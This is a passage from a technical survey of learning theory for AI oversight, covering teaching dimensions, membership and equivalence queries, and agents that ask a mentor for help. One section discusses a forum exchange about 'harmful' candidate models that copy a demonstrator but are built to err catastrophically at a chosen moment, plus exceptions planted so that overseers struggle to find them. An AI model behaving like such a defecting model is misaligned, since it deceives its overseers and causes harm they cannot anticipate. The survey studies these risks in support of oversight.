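The VC dimension limits the size of recursive teaching sets, though not of ordinary ones. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) proved that a finite class of VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most 39.3752d² − 3.6330d. In the worst known examples, the recursive teaching dimension is 5/3 times the VC dimension, far below this bound. Hu and colleagues also found that in large classes drawn at random, the recursive teaching dimension is nearly always smaller than the VC dimension.

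Nobody has found a class whose no-clash teaching dimension exceeds its VC dimension. *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) listed whether such a class exists as a key open question. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (April 2026) offered a proof that no such finite class exists, but the proof has a gap.

The argument sets rules aside in rounds. Each round looks for rules that can be distinguished from every other remaining rule by d of their labels, where d is the VC dimension, and uses those labels as the rule's teaching set. Two rules chosen this way cannot clash, because the teaching set of the one set aside first excludes the other. The proof depends on every round finding at least one such rule.

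This can fail in the first round. One example has five items in a ring and ten rules: five that mark two neighbouring items as dangerous, and five that mark three items that are not all in a row. The VC dimension is 2, since every pair of items gets all four combinations of labels and no three items get all eight. But for any rule and any two items, some other rule gives those two items the same labels. Every rule therefore needs at least three cases, and the procedure has nothing to set aside. Hu and colleagues mention several known classes whose recursive dimension exceeds their VC dimension, which would be impossible if every round succeeded.

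The bound may still be true. It holds for the ring, where two well-chosen cases per rule are enough to avoid clashes. In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske still called the general question open, but they settled it for one family of classes. In this family, the items are the points of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each rule marks one point and its direct neighbours. Two cases per rule are always enough, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete.

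### When the overseer and the learner read the choice differently

For an overseer, what happens when someone departs from one of these schemes matters more than how many cases the scheme uses. The most likely departure is leaving out a case, but Goldman and Mathias's test covers only adding true ones. Suppose item 700 is dangerous and the overseer forgets to show it. A recursively taught learner then sees no cases, just as it would if nothing were dangerous, so it concludes that nothing is dangerous.

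The overseer may also not know about the scheme. Suppose they check whichever item comes up first, find it safe and report it. This label eliminates only one of the 1,001 rules. Of the remaining 1,000, 999 classify an item as dangerous, and a learner that expects subset teaching discards all 999. If the overseer follows the scheme but the learner does not, the same 1,000 rules remain, and the learner may block a harmless item.

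The running example has the same problem. An overseer who labels 1110 "block" after an incident may be reporting what happened, and condition 3 may have held by coincidence. A learner designed for recursive teaching infers the rule "1, 2 and 3" from this case and lets through 1100 and 1101. A learner that tracked the version space would keep all eight rules that were still possible.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it does more damage to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. In one of their examples, a robot that knows the pavement is allowed watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether the grass is allowed too. A literal person takes any good route, which means the grass half the time if it is allowed. A pedagogic person knows that the robot is learning and wants to show it what is allowed, so they always take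 the grass if they can. Suppose the person keeps to the pavement and the robot starts from even odds. If it assumes the person is literal, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person is actually literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that the literal reading is the safer assumption in any task where the person and the robot share one payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

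U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. The pairing of a literal person with a pedagogic robot therefore ranks last, because the robot infers more from the person's behaviour than it should.

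Under the second inequality, a person counts as "pedagogic" only if they choose behaviour that helps a literal learner. The overseer in recursive teaching does not do this, because they show no cases when nothing is dangerous, and a literal learner learns nothing from that. To get the theorem's protection, an overseer should choose cases that would also work for a literal learner, as ordinary teaching sets do.

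The theorem also assumes that the robot has the right model of a pedagogic person. Milli and Dragan tested this on existing data from 60 people who moved through small grid worlds in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But even with pedagogic people, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan explain this by saying that people vary in how pedagogic they are, but letting the robot estimate this for each person did not help.

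The result comes from only one simple task, and a more accurate model of human teaching might do better. But the pedagogic model was a leading one from cognitive science and was fitted to these same data, so the result gives reason to doubt that a learner can safely infer much from what an overseer chose not to show.

### Overseers who misjudge the learner

The overseer can also be wrong about how the learner works. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) study a learner that gives every rule a score and picks a rule with probability proportional to its score. Each time a rule gets a case wrong, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. A single contrary case eliminates a rule when η = 1, as in the version space, but only makes it less likely when η is smaller.

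Being wrong about the learner's starting scores does limited harm. If the overseer's estimate of every score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, and they teach until they expect an error of ε, the actual error is at most ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁). For example, if the overseer aims for an error of 1% and their estimates are off by up to 20% in either direction, the learner's actual error is at most 1.5%.

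There is no such bound for the learning rate η. Devidze and colleagues show that for any given misjudgement of η, there are tasks on which the overseer stops teaching while the learner's error is still at least one half.

In the running example, suppose the overseer believes that η = 1, shows 1100, 0111 and 1011, and stops. In fact η = 0.5, and all 16 rules started with equal scores. The target gets no case wrong and keeps its full score. Five rivals get one case wrong, seven get two wrong and three get all three wrong, so the total score is 1 + 5/2 + 7/4 + 3/8 = 5.625 times the target's. The learner therefore holds the target with a probability of only 18%. If repeated cases count again, the overseer would have to show all three cases seven times to raise this above 95%.

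Devidze and colleagues also simulated teaching a learner to tell moths from butterflies, with 160 images and 67 candidate rules. Overseers who overestimated the learning rate left the learner with a high error, and those who underestimated it showed far more images than necessary. The overseers seemed to fail mainly because they stopped at the wrong time, rather than because they chose the wrong images. An overseer can deal with this by measuring the learner's progress during teaching instead of predicting it.

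The same paper considers an overseer who has true labels for only some of the cases. If those cases are a large enough random sample, the learner's error stays small, because the sample gives a good estimate of how often each rule is wrong. So when labels are missing by chance, the main effect is that the overseer may need more cases, at least where a small average error is good enough. In one illustration, two images close to the boundary are enough to teach the rule, but an overseer who lacks those two needs six others. The guarantee of small error does not apply when the overseer picks which cases to leave out, because the remaining cases are then not a random sample.

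## Membership queries: what a learner can find out by asking

An overseer who picks the cases has to know the target and the class before teaching starts, but if the learner picks them, the overseer only has to judge one input at a time. In the running example, the learner can start from 1111, which every rule in the class blocks, then switch off one condition and ask whether the new input is still blocked.

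| Question | Answer | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0111 | allow | the rule requires condition 1 |
| 1011 | allow | the rule requires condition 2 |
| 1101 | block | the rule does not require condition 3 |
| 1110 | block | the rule does not require condition 4 |

These four answers identify "1 and 2". With n conditions the method takes n questions, so 20 questions determine the labels of 1,048,576 inputs. No method does better on this class in the worst case. Each question has only two possible answers, and one of them leaves at least half of the remaining rules possible, so 16 rules take at least log₂ 16 = 4 questions. An overseer needs only three cases, however many conditions there are, because the overseer already knows that the target is "1 and 2".

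The learner can also start from a real case. Suppose the overseer labels 1110 "block" after an incident in which condition 3 may have held by coincidence. The label shows that the rule doesn't require condition 4. The learner then asks about 0110, 1010 and 1100, and the overseer answers "allow", "allow" and "block". These three answers are enough to identify the target, so the learner doesn't have to guess why the overseer chose that case.

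*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) applies this method to rules with several groups of conditions, such as "1 and 2, or 3 and 4". Starting from 1100, the learner finds the group "1 and 2". Starting from 1111, switching off any one condition leaves the other pair in force, so every answer is "block" and the learner would wrongly conclude that no condition is required. The paper's algorithm therefore collects a candidate group from each blocked case and later discards any group that would block a case labelled "allow". It succeeds if each group has a fair chance of appearing in a case like 1100, where that group alone causes the block.

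Angluin has a version for any monotone rule that doesn't depend on luck. The learner switches off each condition in turn and leaves it off if the input is still blocked. Starting from 1111, it moves to 0111 and then 0011, where it can't switch off anything more, so it has found the group "3 and 4" after n questions. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc et al., 2022) shows that if k conditions are always enough to settle a label, a different algorithm finds such a set with on the order of k⁸ log n questions, which is fewer than n only when k is small and n is very large.

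### Asking takes at least as many cases as teaching

The questions a learner asks, together with the answers, must form a teaching set. Bshouty proves this by running the learner on the hardest target in the class and supposing that some rival still agrees with every answer when the learner stops. If the rival had been the target, the learner would have asked the same questions, received the same answers and stopped with the same rule, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. Therefore no rival can remain, and the number of questions is at least the teaching dimension.

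A class that takes many examples to teach therefore takes at least as many questions to learn by asking. A learner that has to identify a points system over 20 conditions may need 184,756 questions or more. If a rule may have a single exception, the learner has to ask about every input, just as an overseer who teaches has to label every input. With 20 conditions, that takes 1,048,576 questions, even though there are about 2⁴⁰ rules with at most one exception and counting them would suggest that around 40 questions might be enough.

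### When teaching is easy and asking is hard

The teaching dimension is only a lower bound on the number of questions a learner must ask, and the learner may need many more. Suppose a rule is known to block exactly one of 16 inputs. A teacher can identify the rule with one example, the blocked input, but a learner that hears "allow" each time has to ask 15 questions before it knows which input is blocked.

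Rules that may require some conditions to hold and others to fail include all of these single-input rules. With 20 conditions, a learner that starts with no examples may therefore need 1,048,575 questions, while an overseer can teach any such rule with 21 cases. If the overseer knows a blocked input and shows it first, the learner needs only 20 questions. It flips each condition in turn, and the label changes exactly when the rule depends on that condition.

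In the 16-rule example, the learner has trouble because the labelling "never block" is not in the class but can match the answers to many queries. Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, took such labellings into account. For any labelling h of the inputs, whether or not it is in the class, a specifying set is a set of inputs on which at most one rule in the class agrees with h. The extended teaching dimension (ETD) is the size of the smallest specifying set for the h that needs the most inputs. For the 16 single-input rules, that h is "never block" and the ETD is 15.

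The learner must ask at least this many questions. If the overseer's answers follow h, the learner cannot stop while another rule also fits them. Once only h fits, the questions it has asked contain a specifying set for h.

It also leads to a method. The learner labels each input by a majority vote of the version space, finds a specifying set for that labelling and asks about every input in the set. If all the answers agree with the majority, at most one rule is left. If an answer goes against the majority, it eliminates at least half of the version space. The learner therefore needs at most about ETD × log₂|C| questions for a class of |C| rules. The version in Bshouty's survey uses specifying sets only when no single question splits the version space reasonably well, which gives

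max(ETD, log₂|C|) ≤ questions needed ≤ (ETD / log₂ ETD) × log₂|C| + ETD.

For the running example, the lower bound is 4, which the one-condition-at-a-time method achieves, and the upper bound is 12. Finding a smallest specifying set is NP-hard. A learner can instead always ask the question that splits the version space most evenly. This strategy needs at most ln|C| times the smallest possible number of questions, but the learner still has to keep track of every rule in the class.

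Hellerstein and colleagues found a similar measure for learners that can also propose whole rules in equivalence queries. It is based on certificates, which are sets of labelled inputs that prove a labelling is outside the class. For example, the labels "block" for 1100 and 0011 and "allow" for 0000 prove that "1 and 2, or 3 and 4" is outside the class in the running example, because no rule in that class fits all three.

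Short certificates let the learner make progress whether or not the majority labelling is a rule in the class. If it is, the learner proposes it, and a counterexample eliminates at least half of the version space. If it is not, the learner asks about the inputs in the labelling's certificate. The target cannot agree with the majority on all of them, so at least one answer eliminates at least half of the version space. According to *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension*, Hellerstein and colleagues proved that polynomially many queries of the two kinds are enough exactly when the class has certificates of polynomial size.

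They also showed that the ordinary teaching dimension is a good guide to membership queries alone when the class is projection-closed, meaning that fixing any condition to hold or to fail always gives another rule in the class. The 16 single-input rules aren't projection-closed, because fixing condition 1 to hold turns "block only 0000" into "never block", which isn't in the class. Adding "never block" raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 16, which removes the gap between teaching and asking.

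### Questions that do not help

All these bounds count questions and ignore computing time. *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes*, by Arias, Feigelson and colleagues, makes this point about certificates. A learner may have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out the rule. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) uses cryptography to show that this happens for several common classes.

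Their argument starts with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose each message is a single bit and the target rule is "this string decrypts to 1". Random labelled examples don't help the learner, because it could make them itself by encrypting bits it chooses. A membership query asks the key holder to decrypt a string of the learner's choice. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, and they have built systems that resist it if certain problems, such as factoring certain kinds of large numbers, are intractable. A fast learner that could predict the label of a new encrypted bit after making its queries would break such a system.

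The result therefore covers any class that can express the decryption rule compactly. Under the assumption about factoring, or similar assumptions about RSA or quadratic residues, this includes constant-depth threshold circuits and general Boolean formulas, even formulas that mention each condition at most three times. For these classes, no polynomial-time learner predicts well on every distribution of inputs, even if it can ask questions.

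Some rules block an input if it meets every condition in at least one of several groups, where a condition may be that a feature is absent. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, this class of rules is either learnable in polynomial time without membership queries (for inputs of bounded length) or not learnable in polynomial time even with them. In the proof, every naturally occurring input carries a valid digital signature, and the rule blocks any input without one. The learner can't forge signatures, so any new input it makes up is blocked, and it learns nothing from the answer.

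Membership queries do help with finite automata, which read an input symbol by symbol and keep only a fixed amount of memory. Automata can be learned in polynomial time with queries, but learning them without queries is as hard as certain cryptographic problems. However, the learner must be able to ask about inputs that differ greatly from real cases. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* proves that if the learner may change at most n^0.99 of the n conditions in a real case, queries no longer help it learn automata. This is a problem for human overseers, who may not be able to interpret such inputs. Engineers rarely use membership queries, and the usual explanation is that the algorithms ask about artificial inputs that people can't interpret.

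How much membership queries help also depends on the target being in the class. If the target may lie outside it, the learner can only aim to do about as well as the best rule in the class. *On the Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* proves that if a class can be learned in this sense on every distribution with membership queries, it can also be learned without them.

### Asking for help while acting

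So far, the learner has finished asking questions before anything depends on its answers. A deployed system often has to act on each input as it arrives, and one wrong action may be irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent in this position in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only about the current input.

The agent faces T inputs, one per round. In each round it either picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor's action is carried out and the agent sees it. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never sees a payoff, so it can't learn from near misses.

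Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to go to 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows. The usual goal in online learning is much weaker, since it requires only that the average loss per round go to 0, which allows any fixed number of disasters.

The agent also needs some reason to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action on input x and μ(x, y) the payoff of action y there. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

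|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again.

Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

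The proof divides the interval into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. Local generalization limits the average danger of a wrong action to 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through 450,000 wrong actions safely is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

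The construction needs many more sections than questions, but many fewer sections than rounds. With one section per round, a wrong action would do so little harm that the agent would survive with probability at least e^(−1/2), about 61%, even if it were wrong every time.

### When a mentor is enough

This counterexample uses a class of mentor policies whose VC dimension grows without limit. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent can achieve both goals if it knows a class that contains the mentor's policy, and either the class has finite Littlestone dimension or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Inputs are smooth if no region of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. Plaut and colleagues left open whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary picks the exact inputs.

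Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and follows a policy drawn in proportion to the weights. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, which limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. To limit how dangerous any single mistake can be, it also queries the mentor whenever the input is too far from every earlier input on which it saw the mentor take the proposed action.

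For inputs described by n numbers, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, after a million rounds with n = 1 the regret is about 0.01 and the agent has asked about 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent has asked about 720,000 questions. The theorem shows that the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but for inputs with many features this may happen too late to be useful.

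The algorithm also needs a useful measure of similarity. In the running example, two different inputs are always at least 1 apart if we treat the four digits as coordinates, and the algorithm's threshold for "too far" is below 1. It would therefore ask about every input the first time it came up. That is safe, but it is no better than labelling everything, and it ignores the fact that only 16 rules are possible. Some assumption about similarity is still necessary. If any departure from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and finite VC dimension.

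The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. An agent with no regret causes catastrophes as often as the mentor would.

### Asking when the leading models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does not use a measure of similarity. Its learner imitates a demonstrator, whose choices may be partly random, in an environment that never restarts. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. The only assumption about the demonstrator is that the true model is on the list.

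At each step the learner considers only the leading models. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest, and a model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, which is zero if the leading models agree. Suppose three leading models give "block" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and therefore give "allow" 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The learner blocks with probability 0.6, allows with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

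Let w be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues proved that this model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also proved that, with |A| possible actions, the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time have an expected sum of at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Since this is finite, questions become rare. By another theorem, events that are sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the learner acts, as long as the true model stays among the leading models.

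The numbers in these bounds are enormous. With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the true model drops out with probability at most 1%, but the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵. For the same values, the theorem about unlikely events guarantees nothing unless the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below about 1 in 10^73,000.

In a simulation, the learner asked far fewer questions than the theorem's bound allows. Cohen and colleagues gave it about half a million models of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits when the choices no longer match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this case would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. This is an easy case because the differences between the models show up quickly. Whether the learner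 is practical depends on how it performs when those differences take longer to appear.

### A thousand models and a thousand questions

In a discussion of the same work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter described a hard case with N equally weighted models, only one of them true, and N decisions. Each model dissents from the other N − 1 on exactly one decision. On the decision where the true model dissents, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action, and the learner can't identify that decision in advance.

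Following the majority would be right on every decision but that one. The learner can't tell in advance which decision it is, so it has to ask each time, and an answer that agrees with the majority eliminates only one model. With 1,000 models, it may need about 1,000 questions, while a learner that could halve the list each time would need 10. This is the one-exception class again, and the number of questions grows as 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, rather than as the logarithm of 1/w. The difference is very large if a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe and each bit halves its prior weight.

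Cohen accepted the conclusion for the worst case and added that the bound in the paper is worse still. But he replied that real lists of models don't start out like the worst case. Most wrong models would mispredict the first few observations, so early answers would eliminate large shares of the weight. The remaining models would be able to predict the demonstrator but built to err at some chosen moment. The number of questions would then depend on how much these models weigh compared with the true one, rather than on the tiny prior weight w. Several of them might also err at the same important moment, and one answer would then eliminate them all.

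Another commenter worked this idea out for two actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. The calculation assumes that the true model has weight at least δ, that the harmful models have total weight at most ε, and that asking is always safe. The learner discards every model with weight below δ. It then acts only if the models predicting one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all remaining models predict the same action. The harmful models can't change a decision with a margin above ε, so the learner acts as it would have with the harmless models alone.

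While the surviving weight is well above ε, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more. The total number of questions is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, that is roughly 7 + 10 = 17. In the hard case with 1,000 equal models, where ε is 0.999 and δ is 0.001, the formula gives about 1,000, as it should.

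The first commenter agreed that this settles the number of questions under those assumptions, but doubted that ε/δ is small. If the shortest harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, the ratio is around 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen expected the harmful model to be longer, because it has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. The commenter answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts written out in full, since it may generate that part from a compressed description. Neither had a way to measure the difference. The commenter also questioned the assumption that asking is always safe, because many systems might stop to wait for an answer at the same time.

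## Equivalence queries: overseers who must find the mistake

A learner that asks about one input at a time has to check every input where an exception could be. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule and the overseer has to search for a counterexample.

In the running example, the learner can first propose the rule with all four conditions, which blocks only 1111. Suppose the overseer replies that 1101 should be blocked too. Condition 3 fails in this input, so the target can't require it, and the learner proposes "1, 2 and 4" instead. The overseer returns 1100, the learner drops condition 4, and the overseer accepts "1 and 2". Each counterexample removes at least one condition, so the learner never needs more than four counterexamples. Angluin gives this method for a larger class of rules, in which each requirement can be an "or" of several conditions.

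### Learning an automaton with both kinds of query

Angluin's best-known algorithm, from 1987, combines proposals with membership queries to learn finite automata. A finite automaton's only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. *Optimizing automata learning via monads* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) traces the algorithm on a small target whose inputs are strings of the letter a, of any length including zero. In oversight terms, the target blocks every string except "a" itself.

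Two strings lead to the same state if they get the same label whenever we add the same ending to both. The learner can't try every ending, so it assumes two strings lead to the same state until it finds an ending that gives them different labels.

The learner first asks about the empty string, which is labelled "block", and a, which is labelled "allow". The labels differ, so the automaton must have at least two states. Next the learner asks about aa, which is labelled "block". That matches the empty string, so the learner assumes that aa leads back to the starting state. It now has a complete automaton and proposes it as the rule: block strings of even length and allow strings of odd length.

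The overseer rejects the proposal and returns aaa, which should be blocked. Since a is allowed, adding one more a to aa and to the empty string gives different labels, so the two must lead to different states. The learner therefore adds "one more a" to the endings it checks, and asks about aaaa and aaaaa to fill in the table.

| String so far | Label | Label after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | block | allow |
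| a | allow | block |
| aa | block | block |
| aaa | block | block |
| aaaa | block | block |

The table has three distinct rows, so the new automaton has three states: no a yet, one a, and two or more. The overseer accepts it, so the learner has learned the rule for infinitely many strings from six labels and two proposals.

Neither kind of query does this well alone. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone can never identify the rule, because infinitely many rules of this kind fit any finite set of labels. Equivalence queries alone are enough if the learner proposes all automata one by one, but the number of proposals can be exponential in the number of states.

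With both, the numbers are moderate. University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* has a short proof for a variant of the algorithm. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a target with m states takes at most m proposals. If the alphabet has s symbols and the longest counterexample has length ℓ, the learner also asks at most

m log₂ ℓ + m²(1 + s)

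membership queries. The logarithm comes from a halving search for the point in the counterexample where the proposed automaton goes wrong. With 100 states, 10 symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the overseer judges at most 100 proposals and about 111,000 single strings.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, wrote the original algorithm in a language that lets a computer check proofs about the program. They separated two requirements on the overseer. If every counterexample is genuine, the algorithm stops, and its automaton never has more states than the smallest correct one. For the automaton to be correct, the overseer must also never accept a wrong proposal. A wrongly accepted automaton has too few states, so it misses a distinction that the correct one makes. If the overseer had accepted the first proposal above,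 the learner would have kept a two-state automaton that allows every string of odd length, including aaa and aaaaa.

### Why exceptions become cheap

Suppose the target is "1 and 2", except that it also blocks 0110. A learner that already knows the base rule can propose "1 and 2" alone, and the only counterexample the overseer can return is 0110. Five exceptions take five counterexamples, because the learner adds each exception it finds to its next proposal.

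The number of inputs no longer matters to the learner, but the overseer still has to search them. With 20 conditions, that means finding one wrong label among 1,048,576. In the theorems, the overseer's reply counts as one step, however long the search takes. Someone who planted the exception would have tried to make that search hard.

The learner also has to be able to propose the base rule. Suppose exactly one of n items is dangerous and each rule in the class marks one item, so the class doesn't include "nothing is dangerous". If the learner proposes "only item 7 is dangerous", the overseer can reply that item 7 is safe, which eliminates one rule out of n. The learner can therefore need n − 1 counterexamples. Angluin proved that adding membership queries doesn't help in the worst case, because the overseer can answer "safe" to those too. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019)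 points out that a learner allowed to guess "nothing is dangerous" forces the overseer to name the dangerous item at once.

### Halving the version space

If the learner may propose any labelling, it can always propose the majority vote of the version space, so that each counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Angluin's bound for a class of N rules is therefore log₂ N counterexamples, rounded down. The bound also holds when the learner doesn't yet know the base rule. The class of four-condition rules with at most one exception has at most 272 members, so eight counterexamples are enough, and 40 are enough for rules with 20 conditions.

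The majority's labelling is often not a sensible rule. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give the example of learning a ranking. If the three rankings still possible are ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. No ranking can do all three, so a user would reject the answer as nonsense. They also note that developers usually update a model by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps every proposal inside one class.

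A more careful vote replaces log₂ N with the Littlestone dimension d, which can be far smaller. For each input, the learner picks the label that would leave the version space with the higher Littlestone dimension. At most one of the two labels can leave the dimension unchanged. If both did, an adversary could present that input first, force a mistake on it, and then force d more, which contradicts the definition of d. Every counterexample therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and the learner needs at most d + 1 proposals, including the one the overseer accepts. No learner can do better in the worst case, because an overseer can use as counterexamples the same inputs on which an adversary would force d mistakes. For the class with one dangerous item, d is 1, so the learner needs two proposals however many items there are.

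For learners that must stay inside the class, Chase and Freitag's bound also depends on the certificates described earlier, which are sets of labels that prove a labelling is outside the class. If c labels (with c at least 2) are always enough for such a proof, the learner needs at most cᵈ proposals. With one dangerous item out of n, it takes all n labels to prove that "nothing is dangerous" is outside the class. The bound is then n¹ = n, which equals the number of proposals needed in the worst case.

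### Helpful and unhelpful counterexamples

These bounds allow for an overseer who always returns the least useful counterexample. Suppose instead that the overseer picks one at random. If the learner proposes item 7 and the dangerous one is item 3, the proposal is wrong about both items. If both are equally likely to come up, each round has an even chance of revealing the dangerous item, and the learner needs about two counterexamples on average instead of up to n − 1. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, proved a similar result for every finite class. A learner that knows the distribution the counterexamples are drawn from needs at most log₂ N proposals on average, all of them from within the class.

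In *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, Kumar, Chen and Singla added the overseer who picks the most useful counterexample and one who says only "no". Their comparison includes the class in the running example. The table below compares the overseers for the target "1 and 2", with 20 conditions and a learner that always proposes whichever rule has the most conditions among those that still fit. The entry for an overseer who gives no counterexamples is instead the worst case over all targets and learners.

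| What the overseer returns | Rejections before the learner finds the target |
|---|---|
| Only "no" | up to 1,048,575 |
| The least useful counterexample | 18 |
| A random counterexample, with all inputs equally likely | about 4.5 on average |
| The most useful counterexample | 1 |

The least useful counterexample lacks just one of the 18 surplus conditions, so the learner can drop only that one. A random counterexample lacks about half of the surplus conditions that remain. The most useful one meets conditions 1 and 2 and no others.

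The figure of 4.5 depends on the distribution. If every input that comes up lacks exactly one condition, even a random counterexample settles only one condition, so the number of counterexamples needed is again on the order of n. This is the lower bound that Kumar and colleagues give for random counterexamples.

The single counterexample in the last row is enough because the learner prefers rules with more conditions, as in recursive teaching. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that a learner given the most useful counterexamples needs as many as the ordinary teaching dimension if it has no preference among the rules that fit, and as many as the recursive teaching dimension if it has the best fixed ranking. A perfectly helpful overseer therefore needs no fewer cases than a teacher who picks them in advance, and has to know just as much about the learner.

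How hard an automaton is to learn depends heavily on which counterexamples the overseer returns. Kumar and colleagues report that a learner without membership queries needs exponentially many counterexamples in the worst case, but only on the order of s log s random ones for an automaton with s states and two input symbols. Ibarra and Jiang, in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, found that automata become learnable in polynomial time if the overseer always returns the counterexample that comes first in dictionary order. Always returning the shortest one does not make the problem easier.

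### Deployment and complaints

Braverman and colleagues use equivalence queries to model how developers improve a deployed system. The developer makes a proposal by releasing a model, a user provides a counterexample by flagging a wrong answer, and the developer revises the model and releases it again.

Users don't set out to make the least useful complaint, but they don't sample their complaints from a fixed distribution either. Braverman and colleagues therefore assume only symmetry, meaning that swapping the proposed rule and the target would not change the probability of any counterexample. Random counterexamples meet this condition. So do users who always report the simplest mistake, if "simplest" refers to a fixed order of the inputs. The worst-case overseer for dangerous items does not. When the learner proposes item 7 and the answer is item 3, this overseer returns item 7, but when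 the learner proposes item 3 and the answer is item 7, it returns item 3.

Against any symmetric overseer, a learner for a finite class with Littlestone dimension d needs at most 2d + 1 rounds on average, even if it proposes only hypotheses from the class. If exactly one of a million items is dangerous, the learner needs at most three rounds on average, whereas a worst-case overseer could force 999,999 counterexamples.

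The proof again uses the fact that at most one of two labels can leave the Littlestone dimension unchanged. Suppose the learner proposes rule A, the target is rule B, and some counterexample fails to lower the dimension. If B had been the proposal and A the target, the same counterexample would have had the other label and so would have lowered the dimension. By symmetry, the counterexample is equally likely in both situations. The chance of no progress when A is proposed and the chance when B is proposed therefore add up to at most 1.

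We can treat each round as a game in which the learner picks a proposal, an opponent picks the target, and the learner loses if the dimension stays the same. If the learner knew how often the opponent picks each target, it could pick its proposals with the same frequencies and lose at most half the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can randomise so that it loses at most half the time against every target, even without knowing those frequencies. Each drop in the dimension then takes at most two rounds on average. After d drops only the target is left, and the overseer accepts it in one more round.

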